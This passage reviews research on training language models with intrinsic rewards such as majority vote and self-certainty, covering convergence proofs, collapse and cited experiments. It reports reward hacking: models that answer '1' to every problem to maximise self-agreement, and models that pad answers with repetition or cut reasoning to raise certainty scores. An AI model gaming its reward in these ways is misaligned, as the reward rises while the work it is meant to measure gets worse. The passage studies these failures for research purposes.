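Theorem 1 in He and colleagues' paper describes the result of repeated rounds. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote (A1) and that this answer's probability rises in every round (A2). Under these assumptions, the probability converges to 1 geometrically, with a rate of e^(−1/β), which means that the probability left for all other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round.

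As stated, the assumptions are too weak to support this conclusion. A probability could go from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.575, with each increase half the size of the last. It would rise forever but never reach 0.60.

The proof in the paper's appendix closes this gap by replacing A2 with a stronger assumption. Each real update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. If η is the fraction covered, α stands for e^(1/β), and ε is the probability left for other answers, then:

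ε' = ε × (1 − η × (α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p))

The next step of the proof contains a mistake. It bounds the bracket from above by the value the bracket approaches as p nears 1, but for a given η that is the bracket's lowest value. Using the bracket's value at the starting p fixes this. Since p never falls below its starting value, this gives a valid upper bound, and that bound is below 1. The remaining probability therefore does shrink to zero at least geometrically.

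The stated rate also requires every round to reach its optimum, a condition that appears in the appendix but not in the theorem. Even then, the rate describes only the later rounds. In the worked example, the probability left for other answers falls to 59% of its previous value in the first round, 47% in the second and 41% in the third, and this ratio approaches e^(−1), or 37%. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the ratio would approach 94%.

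A fixed minimum fraction may itself be too much to ask of GRPO. In a simplified model with two possible answers and no clipping or KL penalty, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive how the probability p of the correct answer changes under majority-vote training. For groups of three attempts, their formula makes the speed of change proportional to:

p² × (1 − p)² × (2p − 1)

The speed is zero at p = ½, positive above it and negative below it, so ½ is an unstable balance point. A model that starts slightly above it moves towards always being right, and one that starts slightly below it moves towards always being wrong.

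The formula also shows that training slows down as p nears 0 or 1. When p is close to 1, almost every group of attempts is unanimous, and a unanimous group contributes nothing to a GRPO update. In the long run, 1 − p only halves each time the length of training doubles, so p approaches the same limit as in Theorem 1 but much more slowly than the theorem's geometric rate.

### Measurements on four problems

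He and colleagues tested their assumptions by training a model on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps each. They sampled 1,024 attempts per step so that chance would have little effect on the majority vote. The majority answers started with probabilities of 7% to 15% and ended with probabilities of 98.5% to 99.8%. Their probabilities rose in each of the first ten steps, and the majority answer to each problem never changed.

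On one of these problems, the probability left for other answers fell by 32% to 44% every five steps from step 25 onwards, a nearly geometric decline. On the other three, it fell less evenly. The experiment is good evidence that sharpening can move nearly all the probability to one answer on a single problem, but weaker evidence that the majority answer is stable in ordinary training, because the paper's default setting uses 8 attempts, not 1,024. That setting also has no KL penalty, so it has no β from which to predict a rate.

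A second test held the rewards fixed. The researchers sampled eight attempts at each of 1,024 questions, took a majority vote for each question and made 1,024 updates using those votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Sharpening alone would leave a model right wherever its initial majority was right, so these updates must have done damage that the formula does not describe.

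### CoVo's version of the proof

The CoVo paper, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, similarly claims in Proposition 1 that with majority voting, the probability of the model's most likely response converges to 1 under gradient ascent. The paper shows that the logarithm of this probability keeps rising and cannot exceed 0, and concludes that the logarithm must converge to 0.

This is the same gap as in the main text of He and colleagues. A rising sequence with an upper bound converges, but it may converge to a value below that bound. The paper's proof has no equivalent of the minimum-fraction assumption to rule this out.

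Another result in the same appendix can fill the gap. Lemma 2 gives the speed at which each response's probability changes, for a simplified model that has a separate adjustable score for every response. If the leading response has probability p and always wins the vote, the lemma gives:

speed = p² × ((1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other responses)

This is positive whenever p is below 1. Since p keeps rising, the speed is at least (1 − p)² times the square of p's starting value, so p cannot converge to a value below 1. The repaired proposition guarantees the slower kind of decline found in the GRPO formula, and it still assumes that the winner never changes.

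### Can the majority change?

He et al. argue that the leading answer stays the same because its probability keeps rising, but a rising probability doesn't guarantee that it keeps the lead. A leading wrong answer could rise from 0.40 to 0.42 while the right answer rises from 0.35 to 0.50 and the other answers lose probability. The exact formula rules this out because it shrinks the probability of every answer except the leader by the same factor, but a real network's update may not shrink them equally.

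*PowerFlow* (2026) proves that training converges to the initially most likely answer, without assuming that the same answer wins every vote. The proof assumes that every answer starts with a nonzero probability and that one is strictly more likely than the others. It also replaces the actual vote with its average result over all possible samples, which removes the randomness of sampling.

When the vote is small, the right answer can win by luck even if a wrong answer is more likely. If there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.40, it wins a vote of nine attempts about 27% of the time. In the worked example with β = 1, one lucky win in the first round would raise the right answer's probability from 0.35 to 0.59 and cut the leading wrong answer's from 0.40 to 0.25. Sharpening would then favour the right answer. Small steps make such reversals less likely because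 no single vote has much effect, and the average result over many votes favours the original leader.

The derivation also assumes that the model trains on each question alone. In practice, each update combines many questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so training on the other questions can move the model away from a wrong majority answer.

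### From votes to certainty

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that all intrinsic methods converge towards sharpening the model's initial distribution, but their mathematics supports this more firmly for some rewards than for others.

The clearest case among the certainty rewards is the average log-probability per token, which one version of EM-RL uses. If the current model serves as the reference, a full round of training gives each response a new probability proportional to:

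π(y)^(1 + 1/(β × |y|))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the ratio between any two responses of equal length. Suppose one response is 1.14 times as likely as another (the ratio of 0.40 to 0.35), and β × |y| equals 1. Each round squares the ratio, so it grows to 1.31, 1.71 and then 2.91. With the majority vote, the ratio is multiplied by e each round and reaches 23 after three.

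Certainty training starts more slowly in this example because a small difference in probability earns only a small difference in reward. But as the probabilities separate, the difference in reward grows, which separates them further. By the sixth round, the ratio is larger than under the vote.

He and colleagues also give a general argument, which they describe as a proof sketch. It relies on what they call reward-confidence monotonicity: a more probable response always earns a higher reward. This holds by definition when the reward is the probability of the whole response, as in RLSC.

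Rewarding average log-probability doesn't always strengthen the response the model originally preferred. In the earlier comparison, the 20-token response was more probable overall than the 200-token one, but the longer response had a higher average log-probability and so received a higher reward. Training can then move probability away from the shorter response. The sketch also leaves out self-certainty, the reward used in Intuitor. He et al. say that it needs a separate analysis, although they expect it to favour peaked distributions too.

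Certainty rewards score each chain individually, so training on them can also strengthen an answer that would lose a vote, like the confident 398 in the earlier table. This may introduce a new error or correct an existing one.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

He and colleagues looked for both outcomes by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight attempts per update, and the reward was the average log-probability per token. The researchers tracked the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, and whether the attempt with the highest reward was correct.

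In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, but the model became more confident in it. In the other three, the greedy answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the two corrected runs, the highest-reward attempt was usually right, so the reward pulled the model towards the right answer. In the run that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward attempt kept alternating between right and wrong.

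These results fit the theory well. What the model learned depended on which attempt scored highest, and that attempt usually matched what the model already preferred. Even the corrections were a kind of sharpening, since they strengthened a confident chain of reasoning that the model could already produce.

However, the sample is small, and three changes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The experiment used one small model and one reward, and it had no matching runs with an answer key to show how many of the wrong answers training could have corrected. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of what happened, because the net gain was one problem out of 25, while the model's confidence rose on all 25.

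### Does confidence track correctness?

Sharpening helps when the model's preferred answer is right, so its overall benefit depends on how often that happens. Zhao et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both found encouraging results on average. But sharpening strengthens the preferred answer on each question separately, and an average doesn't show whether that answer is right on a particular question.

The relationship can also change during training. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models learning mathematics with an answer key. They defined "critical tokens" as those where the model is unusually uncertain compared with the rest of the response and where training has clearly changed its predictions. These tokens make up about 5% to 10% of a response and include many of the points where the reasoning could go a different way.

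At the start of training, the average entropy at critical tokens was about 1.6 in both correct and incorrect attempts. It then fell in both groups, but faster and further in the incorrect attempts. By the end, the models were more confident at critical tokens in incorrect attempts than in correct ones, which Chen and colleagues call "hallucinated certainty".

This happened even though the answer key never rewarded a wrong answer. It is probably in part because GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every attempt fails, while training on other questions still makes the model more decisive in general.

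The comparison may have a selection effect. As training succeeds on the easier questions, the remaining wrong attempts come increasingly from questions the model persistently gets wrong. The curves may therefore reflect a change in which questions produce errors, as well as growing confidence in the same errors. They also don't contradict the earlier findings, because those concerned final-answer tokens or whole responses.

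Either explanation is a problem for certainty rewards. If such a reward measured entropy at these critical tokens late in training, wrong attempts would on average receive a higher reward than right ones.

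## What happens when training on these rewards continues?

In most long runs, a model's accuracy rises, often as fast as in training with an answer key, and then falls steeply while the intrinsic reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this collapse. If sharpening were the only effect of these rewards, accuracy would eventually level off instead of falling. Collapse happens with the majority vote and with several certainty rewards, though some models train much longer than others before collapsing.

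### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematical text. At each step, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each and was rewarded for answers that matched its most common answer to the same problem. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with rewards based on an answer key. They tested both versions on three recent competitions that were not in the training data.

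At its peak, self-training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. When the model trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 older AIME problems, its peak accuracy matched that of training with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the self-trained model at first improved as quickly as one trained with the answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training with the answer key eventually reached. Then the reward suddenly jumped, the model moved sharply away from its starting point (measured by KL divergence), and test accuracy collapsed. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1.

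A model that always answers 1 earns the highest possible reward because it always agrees with itself. A model that solves every problem correctly earns the same reward, so the vote doesn't favour solving the problems over always answering 1. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to end at the constant answer when that is easier to learn than solving the problems. Sharpening can't fully explain this outcome, since 1 is very unlikely to have been the model's most common answer to most DAPO problems. The derivation of sharpening treats each question separately, whereas a constant answer spreads from some questions to others.

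The two runs that matched the answer key are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began roughly halfway through the first pass. A pass through MATH takes 750 steps, and accuracy on MATH also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes. Ten passes through the AIME problems take only about 570 steps, so that run may have ended too early to show a collapse.

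Majority-vote training can also ruin a model's answers without ruining its reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored about the same on code and general knowledge before and after majority-vote training collapsed on mathematics. The paper attributes this to the model still writing fairly orderly reasoning and then putting a consistent but wrong answer in the box the program reads. The incoherent text in the DAPO run suggests that longer training can damage the reasoning as well.

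### Tuning delays the fall

Badly chosen settings might have caused these failures, so He and colleagues varied the settings systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with GRPO, using 64 problems per step, 8 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. One pass through the dataset takes about 270 steps. Early in training, majority-vote rewards produced scores on three competitions that matched or beat those produced by answer-key rewards. The vote reward then kept rising while test scores fell, as did reward accuracy, the share of attempts for which the vote and the answer key give the same reward.

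The researchers then changed one setting at a time. A higher temperature makes the randomly drawn tokens more varied.

| Setting | Result with the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 made the pseudo-labels unstable; 1.2 lasted longer than 1.0 but had a lower peak |
| Problems per update | 1 led to collapse within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| Attempts per problem | 32 led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 8 or fewer lasted the full pass |
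| KL coefficient β | 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps compared with 0 |

Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes.

A larger vote is more reliable, but according to He and colleagues it also strengthens the signal in favour of the majority, which is why more attempts make things worse. GRPO probably adds to the effect, because unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update. If 95% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the same answer, a group of 8 attempts is unanimous about 66% of the time, but a group of 32 is unanimous only 19% of the time. Training with the larger group therefore keeps pushing the model towards complete agreement.

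The researchers attribute the very fast collapse with one problem per update to stale rewards, since the model changes many times between making its attempts and learning from the last of them. Part of the difference from the most stable setting may also be that this run updates the model more often. Splitting a batch of 64 problems this way means 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in 20 steps. The most stable setting makes one update per step, or about 1,000 in 1,000 steps.

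### How the formula shapes the failure

He and colleagues also compared five rewards on the same model and problems, tuning the settings separately for each. The rewards failed in three ways, which mostly follow from their formulas.

Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short. Because this reward is biased towards short responses, it favours leaving out a step of working even if the model needs that step to get the answer right.

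The rewards based on average token entropy and average log-probability led models to repeat themselves. After a model has written the same sentence several times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so repetition is an easy way to pad a response with predictable tokens.

Majority vote and self-certainty declined more gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass. The vote depends only on the final answer, so shorter or more repetitive wording doesn't by itself increase the reward. He and colleagues consider self-certainty a gentler form of pressure. One possible reason is that it can be high without forcing the model to choose between plausible tokens, as in the earlier example of a two-way tie.

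Changing the number of attempts or the number of problems per update hardly affected self-certainty training, but the training hardly improved the model's scores. Zhao and colleagues had found large gains with the same reward on other Qwen models, so the weak result may be specific to this model and dataset.

### Better formatting, then worse reasoning

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, using self-certainty, average entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Each training step used 128 problems, with 8 attempts at each. Accuracy generally peaked within 20 steps, about a third of the way through the first pass through the problems, and eventually fell below its starting level. In some runs, the updates to the model became extremely large and its responses suddenly got shorter.

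For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers sorted the responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

| Responses | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |

A grader that accepts only correctly formatted answers would count 260 right answers at the start and 288 after 20 steps. Regardless of format, the number of right answers went from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to format its answers properly but wasn't solving more problems. By step 40 it had only 261 right answers in either format, 30 fewer than at the start. The paper's text gives 235 instead of 261, but 235 is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.

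Zhang and colleagues attribute both phases to the loss of what they call transitional words, such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words often appear where a model reconsiders a step or adds a reason, and they tend to have high entropy because the response could continue in many ways. Training that lowers entropy therefore makes them rarer. At first this helps a model that reconsiders too often reach a final answer before it runs out of space. Later the model stops checking its reasoning and commits to its first idea.

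The word counts partly support this account. With self-certainty training, the frequency of transitional words fell by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 steps, and by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen3-4B, it fell by about 17% in the first 20 steps and then stayed roughly level, so the loss of these words can't be the main cause of any later decline in that model's performance. The counts also don't show that losing these words makes reasoning worse, since a model whose reasoning is getting worse for another reason might use fewer of them too.

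The researchers also argue that a model needs high entropy at the start to benefit from this training. They averaged the parameters of a base model with those of its instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruct model had starting entropies of at least 0.489 and improved clearly. A 20% mixture, at 0.436, and the pure instruct model, at 0.377, barely improved. But instruct models usually format their answers correctly already, so the mixtures differed in how much formatting they had left to learn as well as in entropy.

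He and colleagues dispute that high entropy makes training succeed. The base models they compared started with higher entropy than versions with further training, yet performed worse and collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible if high entropy mainly indicates room for quick early gains and is a poor predictor of how long they will last.

### Programs with less and less reasoning

Code is a useful test because running a program gives an independent check of whether it works. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. The model's developers had already fine-tuned it on 800,000 reasoning examples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The study leaves out the majority vote because two correct programs can look completely different, so agreement is hard to define without running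 them.

The researchers compared four certainty rewards with GRPO rewarded by test cases. On LiveCodeBench, the test-case version reached 15.4% after 100 steps. The average-entropy reward did better at first, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but then declined. Self-certainty peaked at about 15.2% near step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200.

Between steps 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward. With test cases, they stayed at about 5,300. A measure of reasoning-related words fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, but was 11.4 with test cases. Responses in mathematics similarly lost transitional words.

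All four rewards are averages over tokens, so the model can raise them either by skipping its uncertain exploration or by adding predictable text. Jin and colleagues saw both. In some runs with 16 attempts per problem, training on three of the rewards ended with responses close to the 8,192-token limit and entropy near zero. With 8 or 12 attempts, training on the same three rewards ended with short responses. So the formula alone doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

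After about one pass through the training data, the researchers also checked how well certainty separated correct programs from incorrect ones. Training with self-certainty had raised certainty scores for both, and the two sets of scores overlapped more than in the model trained with test cases. As training continued, the reward became a worse guide to correctness.

Another comparison used random rewards, which are unrelated to response quality. In runs that allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the small model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards, 14.5% with the best certainty reward and 18.5% with rewards based on test cases. On AIME mathematics problems, it scored higher with random rewards than with any of the four certainty rewards. Much of the effect of certainty training on this model may therefore have had little to do with rewarding certainty.

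Some of the damage was reversible. When the researchers switched the reward from self-certainty to test cases at step 50, the model reached 15.1% within 40 more steps, close to the result of using test cases throughout. Switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. A model trained on average entropy still reached 14.8% after a switch at step 105, even though its entropy had collapsed by then.

### Why some models last longer

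Some models withstand this training much better than others. He et al. ran majority-vote training on 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout for a version of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics was also stable. All the Llama models eventually collapsed. The base model collapsed first, at about step 40, followed by the mathematical versions, then one fine-tuned on examples, and finally the instruct model.

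Newer Qwen models remained stable for longer than older ones. Smaller models also outlasted larger ones in two comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3B Llama-based model lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8B counterpart. The researchers suggest that larger models adapt more quickly to errors in the reward, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

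He et al. attribute the difference between the model families to a fundamental advantage of Qwen. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen et al. (2026) tested whether earlier training could explain the difference instead. They first trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with 1,024 problems for each intrinsic reward. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. Majority-vote rewards produced lasting improvement in mathematics and science, but only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

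The researchers then varied how they trained Llama3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. One version learned from worked reasoning on about 43,500 mathematics problems, and another learned from only the final solutions to the same problems. Some versions also had extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After reinforcement learning with the majority-vote reward, the versions that had seen worked reasoning improved, especially those with the extra pretraining. The versions that had seen only solutions did not improve, and the standard instruct model stayed flat or got worse.

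This shows that a Llama model can benefit from the majority vote with the right preparation, so the model family itself isn't the obstacle. But that preparation relied on labels, because the researchers had kept only worked examples whose final answers were correct.

The results for self-certainty are harder to reconcile. Self-certainty was one of the two most stable rewards in the five-way comparison by He and colleagues, but it failed everywhere in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and had the steepest decline in the main code experiment. Some of these other runs were longer than the five-way comparison, which covered only one pass. But the code model had lost most of its reasoning after only 100 steps, so run length can't fully explain the difference. A ranking of rewards from one model may not apply to another.

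### Collapse as a forecast

He and colleagues propose using these failures to help developers choose which base model to train with an answer key, because full trial runs are expensive. Developers would train each candidate on the majority vote and record its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A later collapse should mean that the model's confidence better matches its correctness, and therefore that it will learn more from answer-key rewards.

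In tests on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, models that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with an answer key. The Model Collapse Step also predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in one attempt with its success rate in 256. In the fastest setting, the collapse runs needed about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with the answer key.

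Reward accuracy falls below the 1% threshold only when the model gives the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt, across almost all problems. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, giving one wrong answer five times and other wrong answers three times. The vote gives those last three attempts a reward of 0, as an answer key would, so reward accuracy is 37.5% even though every attempt is wrong. A model's test scores may therefore drop long before its Model Collapse Step.

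The training needs no labels, but measuring the step requires them, because He and colleagues define reward accuracy by comparison with an answer key. Their claim that the method needs no labels therefore holds only for the training. A developer without labels would need a substitute, such as the point at which the votes become almost unanimous, and the experiments don't show whether that predicts equally well.

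The evidence for the prediction is promising but limited. In the fastest setting, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. A strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between the three early collapses and the four later ones. The measure would then identify unsuitable models but help little in choosing among the good ones. Smaller models also lasted longer than larger ones, which suggests that the collapse step reflects more than how well a model's confidence matches correctness.

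### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that all intrinsic methods eventually fail, whatever the settings. Several research groups have seen the same rise and fall, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports that majority-vote training also collapsed in its experiments. Collapse is not limited to very small models. When Shafayat et al. repeated their experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, training collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH and had mixed results on the AIME problems.

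The timing varies so much that step counts are a poor guide. Steps can differ in their number of problems and attempts, so the table below gives some of the turning points in total attempts.

| Model and reward | Attempts per step | Turning point | Attempts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models, certainty rewards | 1,024 | Peak by about step 20 | About 20,000 |
| 1.5B reasoning model on code, average entropy | 1,024 | Peak at step 30 | About 31,000 |
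| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | 512 | Peak at steps 400–600 | 205,000–307,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority vote, most stable settings | 512 | Collapse near step 1,000 | About 512,000 |

The majority-vote runs lasted for roughly ten times as many attempts as the certainty runs, although the models and problems also differed. A model may therefore seem immune only because its run was short. Zhang and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving throughout its training on certainty rewards, but the word counts for their other models stop at step 80. The larger Qwen2.5-Math model trained on the majority vote also showed no obvious problems at that stage.

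Collapse isn't inevitable in theory either. A model that gives the same constant answer to every problem earns the highest reward, but so does a model that always repeats its own answer to each problem, right or wrong. If all the attempts in every group agree before the constant answer spreads to every problem, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce and training stops changing the model. This may help explain why runs on very few problems often remain stable.

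Some of He and colleagues' results are exceptions to their conclusion. The model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 kept a high reward accuracy throughout training, and self-certainty did not collapse when they added a KL penalty.

Jin and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, report the clearest contrary result. The model scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench when trained with self-certainty and 34.6% when trained with test cases. The self-certainty lead appeared early and lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer version, the two methods were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%, and test cases did slightly better in mathematics.

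The researchers suggest that certainty rewards work once a model is capable enough. Size alone can't explain this, because a 7B model specialised in code did worse with all four certainty rewards than with test cases. Qwen3-4B was already a much stronger reasoner. It scored above 60% on AIME 2024 after training with either kind of reward, while the 7B model stayed below 10%. This fits the evidence from Llama that earlier training in reasoning matters more than size.

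The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most of the training problems are mathematical, so we don't know whether much stronger models would collapse. Even a stable run wouldn't fully settle this, because collapse might still come later. It is more useful for a developer to know whether the gains arrive well before the decline. Qwen3-4B's gains did, with no decline for at least one pass through the problems, but Qwen2.5-3B began losing correct answers before it had finished its first pass.

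## How does a shortcut spread across many problems?

Majority-vote training can turn a cue that a model usually follows into a rule that it always follows. In an invented example, a model chooses between two diagnoses for each of many patients. One detail in each patient's notes, such as age group, points to the right diagnosis in 90% of cases. The model follows this cue in 70% of its attempts, both when the cue is right and when it is wrong.

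For every patient, the diagnosis that the cue suggests is therefore the model's most common answer. Sharpening raises its probability from 70% to 100%.

| Cases | Share of patients | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Atypical | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 66% | 90% |

The trained model would score 24 points higher than before on a benchmark with the same mix of patients, although it now ignores everything in the notes except the cue. In a hospital where the cue was right only 40% of the time, it would score 40% and the untrained model 46%.

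In the example, attempts split 70 to 30 in favour of the cue for typical and atypical patients alike, so the vote counts don't show whether the majority answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains that taking more samples makes chance results rarer but can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often. A vote of nine attempts follows the cue about 90% of the time, which makes the pseudo-label right for 82% of all patients and 10% of the atypical ones. With a very large vote, the pseudo-label is right for 90% of all patients and none of the atypical ones.

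So far, sharpening each case separately is enough to explain the result. But a real model would follow the cue more on some cases than on others, and the right diagnosis might be narrowly ahead for some atypical patients. Sharpening those cases separately would preserve the right answers, but training on the other patients could still reverse them if it affects those cases strongly enough.

### Thirty-two problems or five hundred

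He and colleagues found that whether a model collapses can depend on the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed.

The researchers repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, which change the random choices during a run. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Too much repetition can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32, about 37 times in the set of 512 and about once in the largest set.

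He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas training on a large set changes its behaviour everywhere. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since a model that collapses will also move away from its starting point.

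A harder test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the answer key, and the model was becoming increasingly certain of its wrong answers. Its scores on two sets of competition problems still improved.

Another experiment showed that training on one problem can change the answer to another. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong. Its greedy answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The model had corrected the same two problems in the earlier experiment with 25 problems, so they were already known to benefit from sharpening. Training on one problem probably made the model more decisive on others too, which helped where its most confident reasoning was right.

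The threshold between 128 and 512 problems is specific to this model and setup. For example, Shafayat and colleagues' AIME run used 919 problems and did not collapse.

### A direction that all problems share

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of dataset size. The theory starts with a problem that has two possible answers, + and −. If the model gives + a probability of p, the logit z is log(p/(1 − p)). The logit is zero when the answers are equally likely, positive when + is more likely, and negative when − is more likely.

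Suppose the model attempts the problem three times. Under GRPO, a unanimous group contributes nothing, and every two-to-one split pushes the logit towards the majority answer by the same amount. A split in favour of + has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), and a split in favour of − has a probability of 3p(1 − p)². The average push is proportional to the difference between them:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Ding calls F the drift. It is the *Co-RL* formula written for the logit instead of the probability, so it also always favours the current majority answer.

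The next step connects the problems. Each problem's logit has two parts:

z = u + λv

Here u is specific to one problem, and all problems share v. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a particular number or answer format. The constant λ sets how strongly v affects each answer.

An update changes a problem's own u only when that problem is in the batch, but every problem in every batch contributes to v. With N training problems, the average speed at which one problem's logit changes is proportional to:

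F(z)/N + λ² × (the average of F over all problems)

The first term is separate sharpening, which slows as the dataset grows. The second term is the shared push, which doesn't slow. λ appears twice in the second term because it determines both how much each problem moves v and how much v then moves each problem.

If half the problems favour + and half favour − equally strongly, their contributions to v cancel out. Random sampling then shifts all the logits slightly towards +. This makes the model slightly more confident on problems that favour + and slightly less confident on those that favour −.

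The drift F grows in size with confidence until |z| reaches 1.317, where the favoured answer has a probability of about 79%, and then shrinks. The problems that favour + now contribute more to v than the others do if |z| is below 1.317, so the shift grows, but above that value they contribute less and the shift shrinks. Ding's theory therefore predicts that a shared bias can grow only while the model is uncertain about many of its answers.

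### Two processes in a race

As training sharpens the model's answer to each problem separately, the model gradually becomes confident enough to stop the shared bias from growing. This takes time in proportion to the number of problems, while the growth rate of the bias doesn't depend on that number. A larger dataset therefore gives the bias more time to grow, and it may reverse the answers it opposes before the model becomes confident in them.

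Let a be the size of each logit at the start, which Ding calls the initial confidence, and F\* the largest value of the drift, about 0.096. By the time sharpening ends the period of growth, the shared bias has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where:

Λ = λ² × N × ln(F\*/F(a))

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely once this amplification Λ passed about 2.6, which corresponds to a 13-fold growth of the bias. Solving for N gives the critical number of problems:

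N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F\*/F(a)))

With λ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Initial confidence a | Probability of the favoured answer | ln(F\*/F(a)) | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.514 | about 506 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.057 | about 4,530 |
| Above 1.317 | Above 79% | – | No collapse predicted |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not fitted to a language model. The first is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found only because of the choice of λ. With λ = 0.2, it would be about 126.

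The simulations used the same simplified equations, with random sampling and actual votes. The initial majority was right on 80% of problems. In runs that collapsed, every problem ended with the same answer, so the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to 50%. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, the transition occurred at about 536 problems. When every problem started above the 1.317 limit, no answer changed in any of 18 settings, even in very long runs.

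The theory fits several observations from language models. The shared bias grows with each update rather than with each pass through the data, so a model can collapse on a large dataset before it has seen most problems twice. Models whose answers are more concentrated at the start should also be harder to destabilise, which fits the early collapse of high-entropy base models.

The findings on the number of attempts are harder to reconcile. In Ding's simulations with GRPO, increasing the attempts per problem from 3 to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557, so larger votes made training safer. But a study by He and colleagues found that collapse came sooner with 16 or 32 attempts than with 8. Both results could be true if larger votes raise the critical number but speed up training on a dataset already far above it, though neither study tested this.

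Ding also describes how shared learning can prevent collapse. If sharpening on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to other problems, all the problems become secure sooner. When this effect was strong in the simulations, no dataset was large enough to cause collapse. The effect resembles the increased decisiveness that may explain the results on the two unseen problems in the experiment by He and colleagues.

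### Testing the theory on a small network

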